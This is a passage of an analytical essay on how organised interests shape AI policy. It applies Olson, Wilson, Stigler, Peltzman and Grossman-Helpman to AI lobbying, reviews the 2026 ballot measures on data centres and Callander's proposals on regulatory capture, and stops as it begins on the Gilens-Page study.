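By the same arithmetic, one wealthy donor might pay for a campaign that benefits the whole public. A donor who cared only about the $200 would get $4 from the $10 million campaign. To fund it out of self-interest, a person would need a stake of more than $500 million. American regulators typically value saving one life at somewhat above $10 million, so by that measure even fear for one's own survival would not be enough. But the campaign is worth $1 billion to everyone together. A donor with $10 million to spare would fund it alone if they valued a dollar gained by a stranger at more than one cent of their own money.

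Olson's theory allows for such people. He wrote that when members expect an incalculably large benefit, even a tiny share of it may exceed the cost, which can turn a large group into a privileged one. He had utopian movements in mind, but someone who believes that AI could end human life may see the stakes in a similar way. Donors who hold this view have funded AI safety groups in American elections. Their money makes the contest less lopsided than a comparison of firms with citizens would suggest, though they spend it according to their own judgement of what the public needs, which may differ from what the public wants.

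### Influence without an organisation

The economist Richard Wagner pointed out in a review of Olson's book that groups without a lobby, such as consumers or farm labourers, can still get laws passed in their interest, because candidates offer such laws hoping to win their votes. In an appendix added in 1971, Olson called the point "certainly correct", but said his book explained why some groups organise and did not try to explain all the ways in which unorganised people affect policy.

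Politicians can also act on how they expect voters to react. A senator who thinks voters will blame her for an AI disaster may back compulsory testing now, although no group has asked her to. This depends on voters finding out how she voted. Most will not look it up, so a journalist or a rival candidate has to tell them, and the rival will do so only if it wins votes.

Having an organisation does not guarantee influence. In the mid-twentieth century, the National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million in a year on politics, a large sum at the time, but some observers regarded its support for a bill as the "kiss of death".

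The free-rider problem is a better reason to expect that the public will have too few lobbyists than to expect that Congress will ignore the public. How Congress responds depends largely on what politicians believe voters will do. Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue in the 2026 midterms, though the exit polls suggested that it mattered to many voters. A member of Congress who believes the exit polls has a reason to act for people who have never joined a group or written a letter.

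## Which gains and losses from AI are concentrated

Olson's theory predicts that a few firms with billions at stake will organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. Whether that favours faster AI depends on who gains and who loses from it. The argument's second premise, that the gains go to a few and the risks fall on everyone, describes some effects well. But faster AI would also bring small gains to nearly everyone and heavy losses to particular people, such as translators and families living beside data centres.

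### Four kinds of politics

In the 1970s the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on few people or on many (explained in Gustavsson 1980, *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*). Wilson counted a subsidy for one product as a concentrated benefit and unemployment pay as a widespread one. A levy on a single industry and a road that destroys one community are both concentrated costs.

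| | Few people bear the costs | Many people bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Few people benefit** | Interest-group politics (rules on unfair labour practices) | Client politics (sugar subsidies) |
| **Many people benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics (car safety laws) | Majoritarian politics (the creation of Social Security) |

Sugar subsidies raise the price of sugar slightly for every American shopper and bring large sums to a handful of growers, according to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter for students of political analysis. The growers defend the subsidies tirelessly, while most shoppers don't notice them. Wilson expected the winners in client politics to keep the policy out of public view, so that those who pay for it would have no reason to organise.

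Entrepreneurial politics is named after the politician or campaigner who has to organise the many against the few. For example, Congress passed car safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised businesses. Wilson noticed that the backers of such laws usually direct public anger at an "evil", if possible a corporate one. They have little reason to compromise, because doing so would weaken the moral appeal that won them support.

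In interest-group politics both sides have organisations, so neither wins permanently. Unions and employers, for example, keep disputing what counts as an unfair labour practice. Majoritarian politics has no strong organisation on either side. When Congress created Social Security, the public pension system, in 1935, the Great Depression and large Democratic majorities probably mattered more than any lobby.

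Wilson classified policies rather than technologies, so the same AI company can be the client of one bill and the target of another. Texas exempts data centres from its sales tax, at a cost approaching a projected $3.3 billion, according to figures from the research group Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). That is about $100 per Texan, but a large saving for each company that builds there. A federal law requiring safety tests before release would reverse the pattern, since a few developers would pay and everyone would share the protection. The second premise is, in effect, that policies for speed resemble the Texas exemption and policies for restraint resemble car safety laws.

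Even client politics can fail once people notice what they are paying. James Talarico won a Texas Senate seat in November 2026 after calling for an end to the tax exemption, and a community organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had connected it with the closing of their schools.

Gustavsson found a weakness in Wilson's scheme: the label depends on the starting point. Compared with having no income tax, a high top rate takes from a few people and gives to many. Once the rate exists, a cut from 65% to 60% looks like a gift to a few at everyone else's expense. Similarly, American companies can now release an AI model without a licence, so a licensing law looks like a cost imposed on a few firms. If Congress had required licences from the beginning, the firms would have to lobby for an exemption, and people who wanted caution would only have to defend existing law.

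### Sorting the effects of faster AI

| Effect of faster AI | Who feels it | One person's or firm's stake | Organised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated gains** | | | |
| Profits from frontier models | A few developers | Billions of dollars | Yes |
| Sales of AI chips | A few manufacturers | Billions of dollars | Yes |
| Rising value of AI firms | Founders, large investors, employees with shares | Up to millions of dollars or more | Yes, through the firms |
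| **Diffuse gains** | | | |
| Cheaper services | Nearly everyone | Small but repeated | No |
| Earlier medical treatments | Future patients | Possibly a life, but few know it is theirs | Only for some diseases |
| Pension funds' holdings in AI firms | Millions of savers | Modest for most | Rarely |
| **Diffuse losses** | | | |
| Catastrophic accident or misuse | Everyone | A life, multiplied by an uncertain probability | Partly, through donors |
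| Misinformation | Readers and voters | Small for most | Rarely |
| **Concentrated losses** | | | |
| Lost work or lower pay | Workers in exposed jobs | Years of income | Some, through unions |
| Competition from models trained on their work | Authors and artists | Part of a livelihood | Some, through professional bodies and lawsuits |
| Noise, water use and construction | Neighbours of data centres | The comfort and value of a home | Often, locally |

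The slogan "concentrated benefits, diffuse risks" covers developers' profits and the danger of a catastrophe. It leaves out diffuse benefits, such as cheaper services and earlier medicines, and concentrated harms, such as lost jobs and noise near data centers.

Developers' gains are concentrated because a small number of firms build frontier systems, as Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. But Ball also expected any capability that was expensive at the time to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. When prices fall that fast, customers keep much of the benefit. Lower prices also put dangerous capabilities within reach of more people, so the diffuse gains and diffuse risks grow together.

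Share ownership is harder to classify as concentrated or diffuse. The $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares that Smith linked to the midterms averages more than $9,000 per American adult, but that average overstates most people's stake in the AI industry, because the richest tenth of households own most of the shares that American households hold. A founder with a billion dollars in one company has a strong reason to lobby for it, while a teacher whose pension fund owns a tiny part of it has almost none and may not know that the fund owns it.

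A concentrated loss doesn't guarantee an effective lobby either. In the invented dispute, where a $10 million campaign adds two percentage points to a side's chances, a worker who stands to lose $300,000 in earnings would gain $6,000 on average from the campaign. Ten thousand such workers could each pay $1,000 and come out well ahead, but only if something stopped them from relying on one another to pay. Unions can do that for their members, and authors can pool their claims in a single lawsuit run by lawyers who take a share of any winnings. A freelance translator with no union has much the same incentive to let others pay as someone who worries about catastrophe.

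Rules that slow AI can also have concentrated winners. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that badly designed restrictions on technology benefit the largest existing companies, which help to shape them, and leave everyone else worse off. American air travel is a precedent. From 1938 until the late 1970s, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge, protecting existing airlines from new competitors and lower fares.

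A costly licence for AI developers might work the same way, because a large company could afford it more easily than a start-up. The leading firms might then support a rule that slowed their rivals but not themselves. A limit on training the largest models, however, would hurt those firms the most. Dickinson's argument is therefore a good reason to ask which firms a particular restriction would hurt, but a weaker reason to expect the industry to welcome restraint in general.

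### People who would gain from speed and have no lobby

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives "future victims of gun violence" as an example of a group that can hardly organise, because its members don't yet know who they are. The same is true of people who would die in an AI catastrophe, and of people who will develop a cancer in 2031 that faster research might have made curable by then. People who will save money on legal advice or tutoring are also unlikely to campaign for cheaper AI, just as future car buyers rarely campaign against car tariffs.

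"The unorganised" are therefore not the same as the people who want AI to slow down. The same person may belong to several of these groups, worrying about AI while standing to gain from a medicine it helps discover. Polls measure the worry more easily than the gain, but any comparison of total welfare has to count both.

AI companies partly make up for future patients' lack of a lobby, because they also want AI to develop quickly. If a company persuades Congress not to regulate drug-discovery models, patients may benefit without having done anything. But a company's interests overlap with theirs only where it expects to make money. Drug companies, for example, had historically not pushed for laws to support orphan drugs, which treat diseases too rare to be profitable. Congress acted after patients with diseases like cystic fibrosis became better organised with the help of politicians such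 as Representative Henry Waxman. A similar effort could win faster approval for medical uses of AI without speeding up the rest of AI development.

People exposed to catastrophic risk from AI also have others acting on their behalf, mainly wealthy donors and campaign groups that regard the danger as urgent. Protection from this risk is harder to win than protection from asteroids, which also pose a small chance of an enormous disaster, because a slowdown in AI has opponents who stand to lose a great deal of money. Hardly anyone opposes defending the Earth from asteroids, though nobody has organised well to demand it.

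A disaster could change this imbalance, because journalists could identify the victims of an AI accident and find their families. People who died because a treatment came a year late would mostly never have known that it could have come sooner. After a disaster, politicians would therefore have more reason to fear blame for allowing a harm than for delaying a cure. Most organised money currently supports faster development, and nobody can say in advance which of these pressures will be stronger.

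### Data centres on the ballot

A family living beside an AI data centre can see the building and may be able to hear it. Wilson would have called this burden a concentrated cost, and it has produced the most effective resistance to AI so far.

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and in 40 of them they chose to limit development. The count comes from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, where Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, sorted the results. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them:

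- five complete bans and twelve partial ones
- three six-month pauses, all in Maine
- four measures that introduced zoning or gave voters a say over large projects
- two non-binding statements of opposition
- one demand for financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks

They also defeated 13 measures in favour of data centres, including four that would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio.

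*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) used a broader count and found that the side favouring restriction won 46 of 47. Most of the difference from Ballotpedia's count comes from Maine, where Lundry includes seven pauses and Ballotpedia three. The median vote for restriction was about 77%.

| What voters decided | Number of measures (Lundry) | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on having data centres | 10 | 81% |
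| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a set size or power demand | 14 | 71% |
| General rules on large projects or zoning | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, made developers of very large data centres post a bond before receiving a tax break, and 87% of voters supported it.

These places are not a random sample of America. In September, citizens' petitions accounted for 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a tracker run by a lobbying firm, and petitions succeed where many people are already angry. But the result is close to national opinion. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 76% of voters in NBC's exit poll said they would oppose a data centre in their community. CBS News found that most Republican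 voters also objected to having one nearby.

People can act together much more easily in local politics. The Wilmington campaign needed 1,122 valid signatures and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Campaigners for a constitutional ban on large data centres across Ohio needed 413,487, almost 370 times as many, and missed the deadline. People who worry about AI in general have no equivalent option, because American voters cannot put a national law to a referendum.

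In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents voted in a recall to remove the mayor and two commissioners who had supported the project. A member of Congress who votes for faster AI development faces a much smaller risk of losing office, because few voters follow such votes.

### Local costs or the pace of AI

Greg Casar, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI, called the revolt against data centres "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Lundry thinks the voters were angry about the cost of living and saw data centres as a part of it they could vote against.

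The measures themselves fit Lundry's reading better, because their limits could also apply to a data centre that trained no AI. In Grove City, Ohio, a development now needs voters' approval if it covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or uses over half a million gallons of water daily. Many of the partial bans elsewhere apply above 25 megawatts. Officials in Monterey Park, California, where 88% of voters approved a ban in June, said it would protect air, drinking water and public health and prevent possible effects on utility rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

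The one exception is also weak evidence about views on AI. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of some 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects. The ballot wording did not mention data centres, so people may just have voted against more procedure.

Surveys also suggest that much of the opposition to data centres is local. In a Stockton University survey of New Jersey voters, Lundry reports, 40% opposed data centres in the country as a whole, 52% in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. At least 25% of the voters therefore opposed them in their own town but not nationally. In a survey by TrueDot.ai, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, 15% harms from AI and 15% strain on the grid. OpenAI paid for that survey and would probably prefer voters to object to their power bills rather than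 to AI. However, researchers at the University of Massachusetts also found mostly local and environmental objections when they asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), they report that 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life.

Concern about AI itself still accounts for some of the opposition. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning a local data centre fell by a third once the project came with safety requirements and help for displaced workers. People who cared only about noise and water would have had no reason to change their answer. A Bowling Green State University poll, cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), found 71% support in Ohio for a temporary statewide ban on new data centres, though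 such a ban would also protect each voter's own town and electricity bill. Local concerns probably explain most of the vote, and concern about AI a substantial minority of it.

Restrictions on data centres affect AI's pace regardless of their motive. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to impose them hold about 45% of planned American capacity, Stanciuc reports. Texas matters most because it has some of the largest sites under construction, including one of 6,400 megawatts meant mostly for Anthropic. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a pause until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. If other places don't take the projects quickly, people worried about their wells and electricity bills could delay frontier AI more than any safety law has.

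Local opposition to data centres would be an unreliable way to slow AI for anyone worried about catastrophe. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects to Wilson's scheme because politics itself decides who bears a cost. Texas, for example, could make data-centre developers pay for new power lines, build their own generators and compensate their neighbours. Some people would still object, since 28% of voters in the TrueDot survey said that politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote. In Wilmington, about 80% of voters voted to overturn the rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. But many opponents would have got what they wanted, and the companies could then build with less resistance while the diffuse risks of AI stayed the same.

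## How organised pressure becomes policy

An organised group still has to get someone with power to act. Neighbours of data centres could do this with their votes. An industry has few votes, so economists have tried to work out what it offers politicians instead and how much influence over policy it gets in return.

### What an industry wants and how it pays

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists often criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, for favouring the railways. Stigler compared this to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. His idea became known as regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that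 he never used the phrase in the article.

In Stigler's account, an industry may ask the state for cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that weaken rival products, or help in fixing prices. Cash is often the least attractive because new firms will enter the industry to share it. The United States limited oil imports by quota from 1959, which by Stigler's figures cost American buyers at least $5 billion a year. A cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every new entrant.

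The industry gives politicians votes and resources, including campaign money, fundraising and party workers. A representative who turns down ten industries will face ten well-funded efforts to elect someone more obliging. The consumers spared ten slightly higher prices rarely organise to defend that representative. Stigler concluded that politics satisfies the strong preferences of majorities, and many strong preferences of minorities, but ignores the weak preferences of both. If so, the fact that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast matters less than how strongly they feel about it.

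George Stigler's best evidence came from weight limits on trucks. By the early 1930s every state had such limits, and trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks were a weaker threat. These factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. Because farmers and road quality affected the limits as well as the railways, the result suggests a contest among several interests more than control by one.

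Stigler's other test was weaker. He expected larger and more urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, since a licence keeps out competitors. He tested this on eleven occupations, but over half of his estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

### Why an industry seldom gets everything

In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman added voters' anger to Stigler's account. A politician who raises a regulated price gains the industry's support but loses consumers' votes. At the price that maximises the industry's profit, a small cut costs the firms almost nothing, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. The cut still pleases consumers, so a politician who wants support from both will make it. The price normally ends up between what the industry wants and what consumers want.

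The same reasoning applies to AI rules. Suppose two weeks of safety testing would suit the AI companies best, because some testing reassures their customers. Requiring a third week would cost them little and might please many worried voters. But if the companies would do best with no testing, even the first week could be expensive, and the politician would have less reason to require it.

Peltzman later softened Stigler's claim that regulation generally serves the regulated industry. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and the 2010 Dodd-Frank law imposed costly rules to make banks safer. Both may do good overall, but large firms bear the costs more easily, and many small banks have closed or merged under the burden. So a rule that helps the largest AI companies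 against start-ups would not prove that those companies designed it.

The Chicago economist Gary Becker described politics in 1983 as a competition between pressure groups. Each group spends money and effort to raise its subsidies or cut its taxes, and other groups pay for what it gains. Becker mainly argued that waste limits this redistribution. Suppose a policy takes $100 from one group to give to another. The payers might lose $110, because they also change what they buy or how they work to avoid the charge, and the recipients might gain only $95 in value. A more wasteful policy gives the payers more reason to oppose it and the recipients less reason to defend it. Competition should therefore favour policies that raise total income, and less wasteful ways of helping a group.

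The oil quotas are hard to reconcile with Becker's argument, since the industry obtained the more expensive form of help. *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) also showed that industries may sometimes prefer trade barriers to more efficient ways of receiving the same income.

People who can't organise also put up little resistance to waste. In the hypothetical dispute between five AI firms and 250 million adults, an adult who gives $50 to the campaign gains two thousandths of a cent from the gift. If a more damaging policy doubled every adult's loss, the gain would be four thousandths of a cent, and the adult would still keep the $50. Becker recognised that a group's success depends on how well it controls free riding compared with its rivals. His limit on waste should work best when a policy hurts another industry or a union, and worst when it spreads a small risk of disaster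 over everybody.

### What a government charges for influence

Grossman and Helpman, whose paper appeared in its final form in 1994, gave the bargain between industries and politicians a mathematical form. Each lobby tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible policy. The government then chooses the policy that maximises

*G* = *C* + *a* × *W*

Here *C* is total contributions, *W* is the total welfare of the population, measured in dollars, and *a* is how much the government values a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. A government may care about welfare out of public spirit or because prosperous voters re-elect it.

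A lobby will pay up to what a policy is worth to its members. If one policy leaves them $1 million better off than another, the lobby can offer $1 million more for it. Contributions therefore rise and fall with the welfare of organised people, dollar for dollar. Those people are also part of the total population, so the government counts their welfare twice, once through the contributions and once through *W*. It acts as if it were maximising

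(1 + *a*) × (welfare of organised people) + *a* × (welfare of everyone else)

Dividing the first weight by the second gives the organisation weight, which is how many times more an organised person's welfare counts in policy than an unorganised person's:

organisation weight = (1 + *a*) ÷ *a*

In the invented dispute, the five firms gain $10 billion from their policy, and the adults gain $50 billion from the opposite one. Choosing the firms' policy lowers total welfare by $40 billion, so the government will choose it only for contributions of at least 40 × *a* billion dollars. The firms will pay at most $10 billion, so a deal is possible only if *a* is below 0.25. This means an organisation weight above 5, which is the ratio of the adults' loss to the firms' gain. In general, the organisation weight is the most that a policy can cost unorganised people, per dollar gained by organised people,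 and still be adopted.

When *a* is zero, the government sells policy to whoever pays, and unorganised people have no influence. When *a* is very large, the weight falls to almost 1 and contributions have little effect on policy.

If everyone belongs to a lobby, the government gives everyone's welfare the same weight, 1 + *a*, so lobbying leads it to choose the policy with the highest total welfare, measured in money. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, which tests the model of the same name, point out that free trade would follow if every citizen had a lobby. The groups might still spend a great deal, since any group that stopped paying would leave the decision to the others.

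Because the formula measures welfare in money terms, it treats an extra $1,000 for a cleaner or a billionaire as the same gain, though the money presumably does more for the cleaner. An outcome could therefore maximise total welfare in dollars and still fall well short of the utilitarian optimum.

In Grossman and Helpman's *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* (1995), unorganised people also have no way to bid for policy and take part only as voters, because politicians don't take the time to hear small offers. This fairly describes someone who is uneasy about AI and belongs to no group concerned with it.

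### Estimates from trade policy

Economists can estimate *a* from tariffs, because a country sets many of them and each one helps a particular industry at a measurable cost. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, simplified the model by assuming that every industry has a lobby but that the people these lobbies represent are a tiny share of the population. Each industry's tariff then follows the rule

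tariff ÷ (1 + tariff) = (1 ÷ *a*) × (output ÷ imports) ÷ *e*

where *e* is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%. An industry with high output gains more from a higher price. Where imports are small or respond little to price, the tariff wastes less, so the government charges less for it.

For an industry whose output is four times its imports, with an *e* of 2, the rule gives a tariff of 25% if *a* is 10 and about 4% if *a* is 49. Low tariffs therefore imply that a government puts a high value on public welfare.

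Goldberg and Maggi studied trade protection in American manufacturing in 1983. They measured it by barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas and anti-dumping duties, because governments negotiate tariffs with one another. They counted an industry as organised if its contributions in the 1981–82 congressional elections exceeded a threshold. Machinery and chemicals qualified, while toys and musical instruments did not. The pattern of protection broadly fitted the model, but contributions had little influence. Welfare had a weight of about 0.98 in the government's decisions and contributions about 0.02. The ratio of the two, *a*, is therefore about 49, and the organisation weight is about 1.02.

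Goldberg and Maggi's margin of error allows an organisation weight between about 1.01 and 1.03. An earlier version of their paper, which put *a* between 50 and 88, implies much the same. They could still rule out the possibility that the government ignored contributions altogether.

Gawande and colleagues report that earlier studies, including one that Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay published in 2000, routinely put *a* above 50 for the United States. Their own estimates, from the tariffs of 54 countries between 1988 and 2000, vary far more:

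| Country | Estimate of *a* | Organisation weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 0.06 | 17.7 |
| Bangladesh | 0.16 | 7.3 |
| Bolivia | 0.68 | 2.5 |
| India | 2.72 | 1.4 |
| Malaysia | 3.13 | 1.3 |
| The highest group, nearly all rich countries | above 10 | below 1.1 |

The ranking of countries by the weight their governments gave to welfare is fairly close to their ranking on an international index of corruption. Governments gave welfare more weight where more of the population was well informed, and less where political advertising swayed voters more easily.

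If an organisation weight of 1.02 also held for AI, companies could win only policies that cost everyone else less than $1.02 for each dollar the companies gained. Lobbying would barely change the pace of development. That would seriously weaken the claim that policy follows organised interests, so it matters how well the estimate applies to AI.

The estimate of *a*, the weight a government gives to public welfare, probably applies less well to other issues than its narrow margin of error suggests. Economists infer *a* from how low trade barriers are, so they can mistake anything else that keeps barriers low, such as a treaty or a president who believes in free trade, for concern for public welfare. The estimate is also an average over many industries. On Stigler's figures, the oil quotas cost buyers at least $2 for every dollar they were worth to the industry. In this model, the quotas could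 have survived only if the organisation weight, which is how much the government values a dollar to the industry relative to a dollar to buyers, was about 2 or more, or if the government also valued them for national defence, their official purpose. The organisation weight may well be close to 1 on average and much higher on particular issues that few people follow.

### Why there is so little money in politics

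In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere and James Snyder and the economist John de Figueiredo asked why there was so little money in American politics. Political action committees, which collect donations for campaigns, gave congressional candidates more than $430 million in 1995–96, according to Grossman and Helpman's *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (2000). The federal government spent about $3 trillion in those two years. If contributions bought policy, companies should have been willing to pay far more for a share of that spending.

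Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that most campaign money came from individuals giving modest sums, mainly because they enjoyed taking part in politics. They also found little sign that contributions changed how members of Congress voted.

The model allows two opposite explanations for small contributions. Industry may have almost no influence, because *a* is high and the government would want more money for a harmful policy than any industry would offer. Or industry may have almost complete influence, because *a* is very low and the government would sell the policy cheaply as long as nobody bid against the buyer. If *a* were 0.001 in the invented dispute, the firms could buy their $10 billion policy for $40 million. Low trade barriers favour the first explanation for trade, because a government that sold protection cheaply would have sold much more of it. Nobody has an equivalent measure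 for AI.

A representative who expects an industry to finance a rival may also give way before the industry spends any money. In a later version of their model, Grossman and Helpman found that groups typically give to both parties, and rarely give more than the minimum needed to influence a party's position. They also found that parties give contributions less weight when more voters understand the issues and when advertising is less effective. Few voters understand the details of AI law, so contributions may carry more weight there than on a familiar subject like taxes.

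### Information, access and agencies

Firms know more than officials do about their own products, so officials need to hear from them. But officials also know that firms have an interest in what officials conclude. A company that warns a test would take six months may be right, or may just want to avoid the test. Much of the research on lobbying is about when an official should believe such a statement.

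*Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) surveys several other routes to influence. Officials have limited time, so groups compete to be heard, and some contribute mainly to get a meeting. Groups also provide research and other help to politicians who already agree with them, which lets those politicians get more done. Many lobbyists used to work for the officials they now lobby, and clients pay for their contacts as well as their knowledge. An industry can use these routes to influence which proposals officials spend time on. A proposal that nobody drafts never comes to a vote, so its defeat does not appear in contribution or roll-call records.

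Groll and O'Halloran also model how a federal agency and an industry bargain over a rule. The agency proposes a level of strictness, and the industry then spends effort pushing it down. Each unit of retreat costs the agency an amount β, perhaps in court cases or hostile hearings. The number α measures how expensive pressure is for the industry, whose own ideal is no regulation. If Congress has given the agency enough freedom, the final strictness is

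agency's ideal − β ÷ (2 × α)

and it can't fall below zero.

Suppose the agency's ideal strictness is 10 and α is 1. If β is 4, the agency proposes 16 because it expects the industry to push back, the industry exerts 8 units of effort, and the rule ends at 8. If β is 20, the agency proposes no regulation and the industry makes no effort. The industry therefore lobbies more when it mostly loses than when it gets everything it wants, so a count of meetings or lobbying expenses could make an agency look independent when it was too intimidated to act.

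In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues published interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen said the industry gained influence through agenda-setting, thirteen through advocacy such as lobbying, ten through influence over academic research, and nine through managing information. They were mostly concerned about weak regulation or none. The interviews predate the second Trump administration. Because they record what experts believed, they are better evidence of which channels exist than of how much each one matters.

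*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one channel of influence, the public comment process. Before a federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to invite written comments from the public and consider them. Companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that only they have the resources to produce. Legal scholars call this information capture.

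Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, sorted the commenters by type, and compared comments of equal length.

| Commenter | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of equal length |
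|---|---|
| Individual | 0.6 times as many |
| Business | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times as many |
| Government body | 2.2 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times as many |
| University | 2.4 times as many |

About half of the comments from businesses cited the commenter's own work, and the differences between types of commenter were too small to be reliable. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. If information capture happens through comments, it seems to come from a few prolific organisations in several sectors, with industry as a whole no worse than the rest.

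This is useful evidence against one version of capture, though it covers only what commenters cite. Tran and colleagues left out extra attachments such as appended reports, where a company might put a large volume of technical material. They also couldn't measure whether any comment changed a rule. They cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies mentioned a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Companies with easier access to officials may also have little need to make their best case in public comments.

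### Callander's race

Callander describes AI regulation as a race because, as AI use grows, officials learn about its harms while the industry gets stronger. The cryptocurrency industry showed how fast market value can turn into political money. Callander notes that the industry drew on the enormous valuations of its largest firms to become the biggest contributor to the 2024 American elections. AI money has since entered elections too.

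Slowing AI down would not by itself help officials understand its harms before the industry is strong enough to block regulation. Suppose officials will understand the main harms once a product has 100 million users, but the industry will be able to block a law once it has 50 million. Slower growth delays both dates, but the industry still gets there first. A slowdown would help only if officials could learn in some other way, such as from laboratory tests or from studying existing systems for longer. Callander thinks laboratory tests reveal only a limited amount about a technology's effect on society.

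Callander's remedies therefore try to weaken the link between market size and political power. One is to give authority over AI to an independent agency. Congress can overrule an agency, but most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a procedure for blocking a vote, so an industry would struggle to get a law passed against the agency. Callander would prefer a new agency devoted to AI, like the department in the Sanders-Casar bill, because he thinks the industry would be less likely to capture it. He asks how finance might look if Congress had created its consumer protection bureau before the abuses of the 2000s instead of after them. A smaller step would be to put one existing agency in charge of AI in advance, so that companies can't take their case to whichever regulator suits them best.

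The same 60-vote requirement makes such an agency hard to create. Groll and O'Halloran add that an agency without enough expertise or staff may in effect hand its rule-making back to the industry it regulates. Callander accepts that capture is a risk. This remedy therefore depends heavily on whether the agency can hire people who understand the technology well enough not to rely on the companies for advice.

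The other remedy is to keep the sources of political power in separate firms. A rich company has less political power if other firms provide the jobs and the products that the public likes. Regulators could influence this by choosing whether to regulate the underlying models or the applications that people use. Callander also hopes that firms in a divided industry would lobby against each other and tell officials things that a united industry would hide.

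Separate firms can still form a coalition, and a few large ones could easily pay for it. Callander also cites his own work with another economist, in which more competition made it harder for officials to get firms to reveal what they knew about harms. Splitting up an industry might therefore weaken it politically without making its firms more forthcoming.

Dickinson also fears capture but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that legislators who act early must guess how a technology will develop, and that agencies then struggle to update the rules because rule-making has become so slow and open to legal challenge. He would rely on general law, such as liability for harm and the prohibition of fraud, which judges can apply to new cases. The disagreement is largely about whether it is harder to undo a bad early rule or to regulate an industry once it has become powerful.

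Congress could give an agency early authority to require information and act on serious dangers, and let it write detailed rules for companies later. This would answer some of Dickinson's objections, but the agency would write those rules when the industry was larger and richer, so the plan would work only if the agency were harder to sway than Congress.

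## Does policy ignore what ordinary citizens want?

The estimates from American trade policy imply that the government gives an organised person's interests barely more weight than anyone else's. Political scientists who compared Americans' poll responses with what the federal government then did reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their work is the best-known evidence for the argument's fourth premise, that policy follows organised and affluent interests.

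In 2005 Martin Gilens wrote that when low- and middle-income Americans disagreed with richer ones, policy was "virtually unrelated" to what the less wealthy groups wanted. In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page added interest groups to the comparison and concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. News outlets reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for it. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) counts more than 8,250 academic works that cite this research and argues that a choice of method produced its most famous finding.

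### What Gilens and Page measured

Gilens's team collected 1,779 questions that American pollsters asked between 1981 and 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy. They estimated how much support each change had at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the government made the change within four years of the poll. It did in 588 cases, about a third.

In the 2014 article, the 50th percentile stood for average citizens and the 90th for economic elites. Gilens and Page also recorded where 43 large interest groups stood on each proposal. They started from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies and added business groups they thought the lists had missed. They combined the positions into an index that rises as more groups support a change and fewer oppose it.

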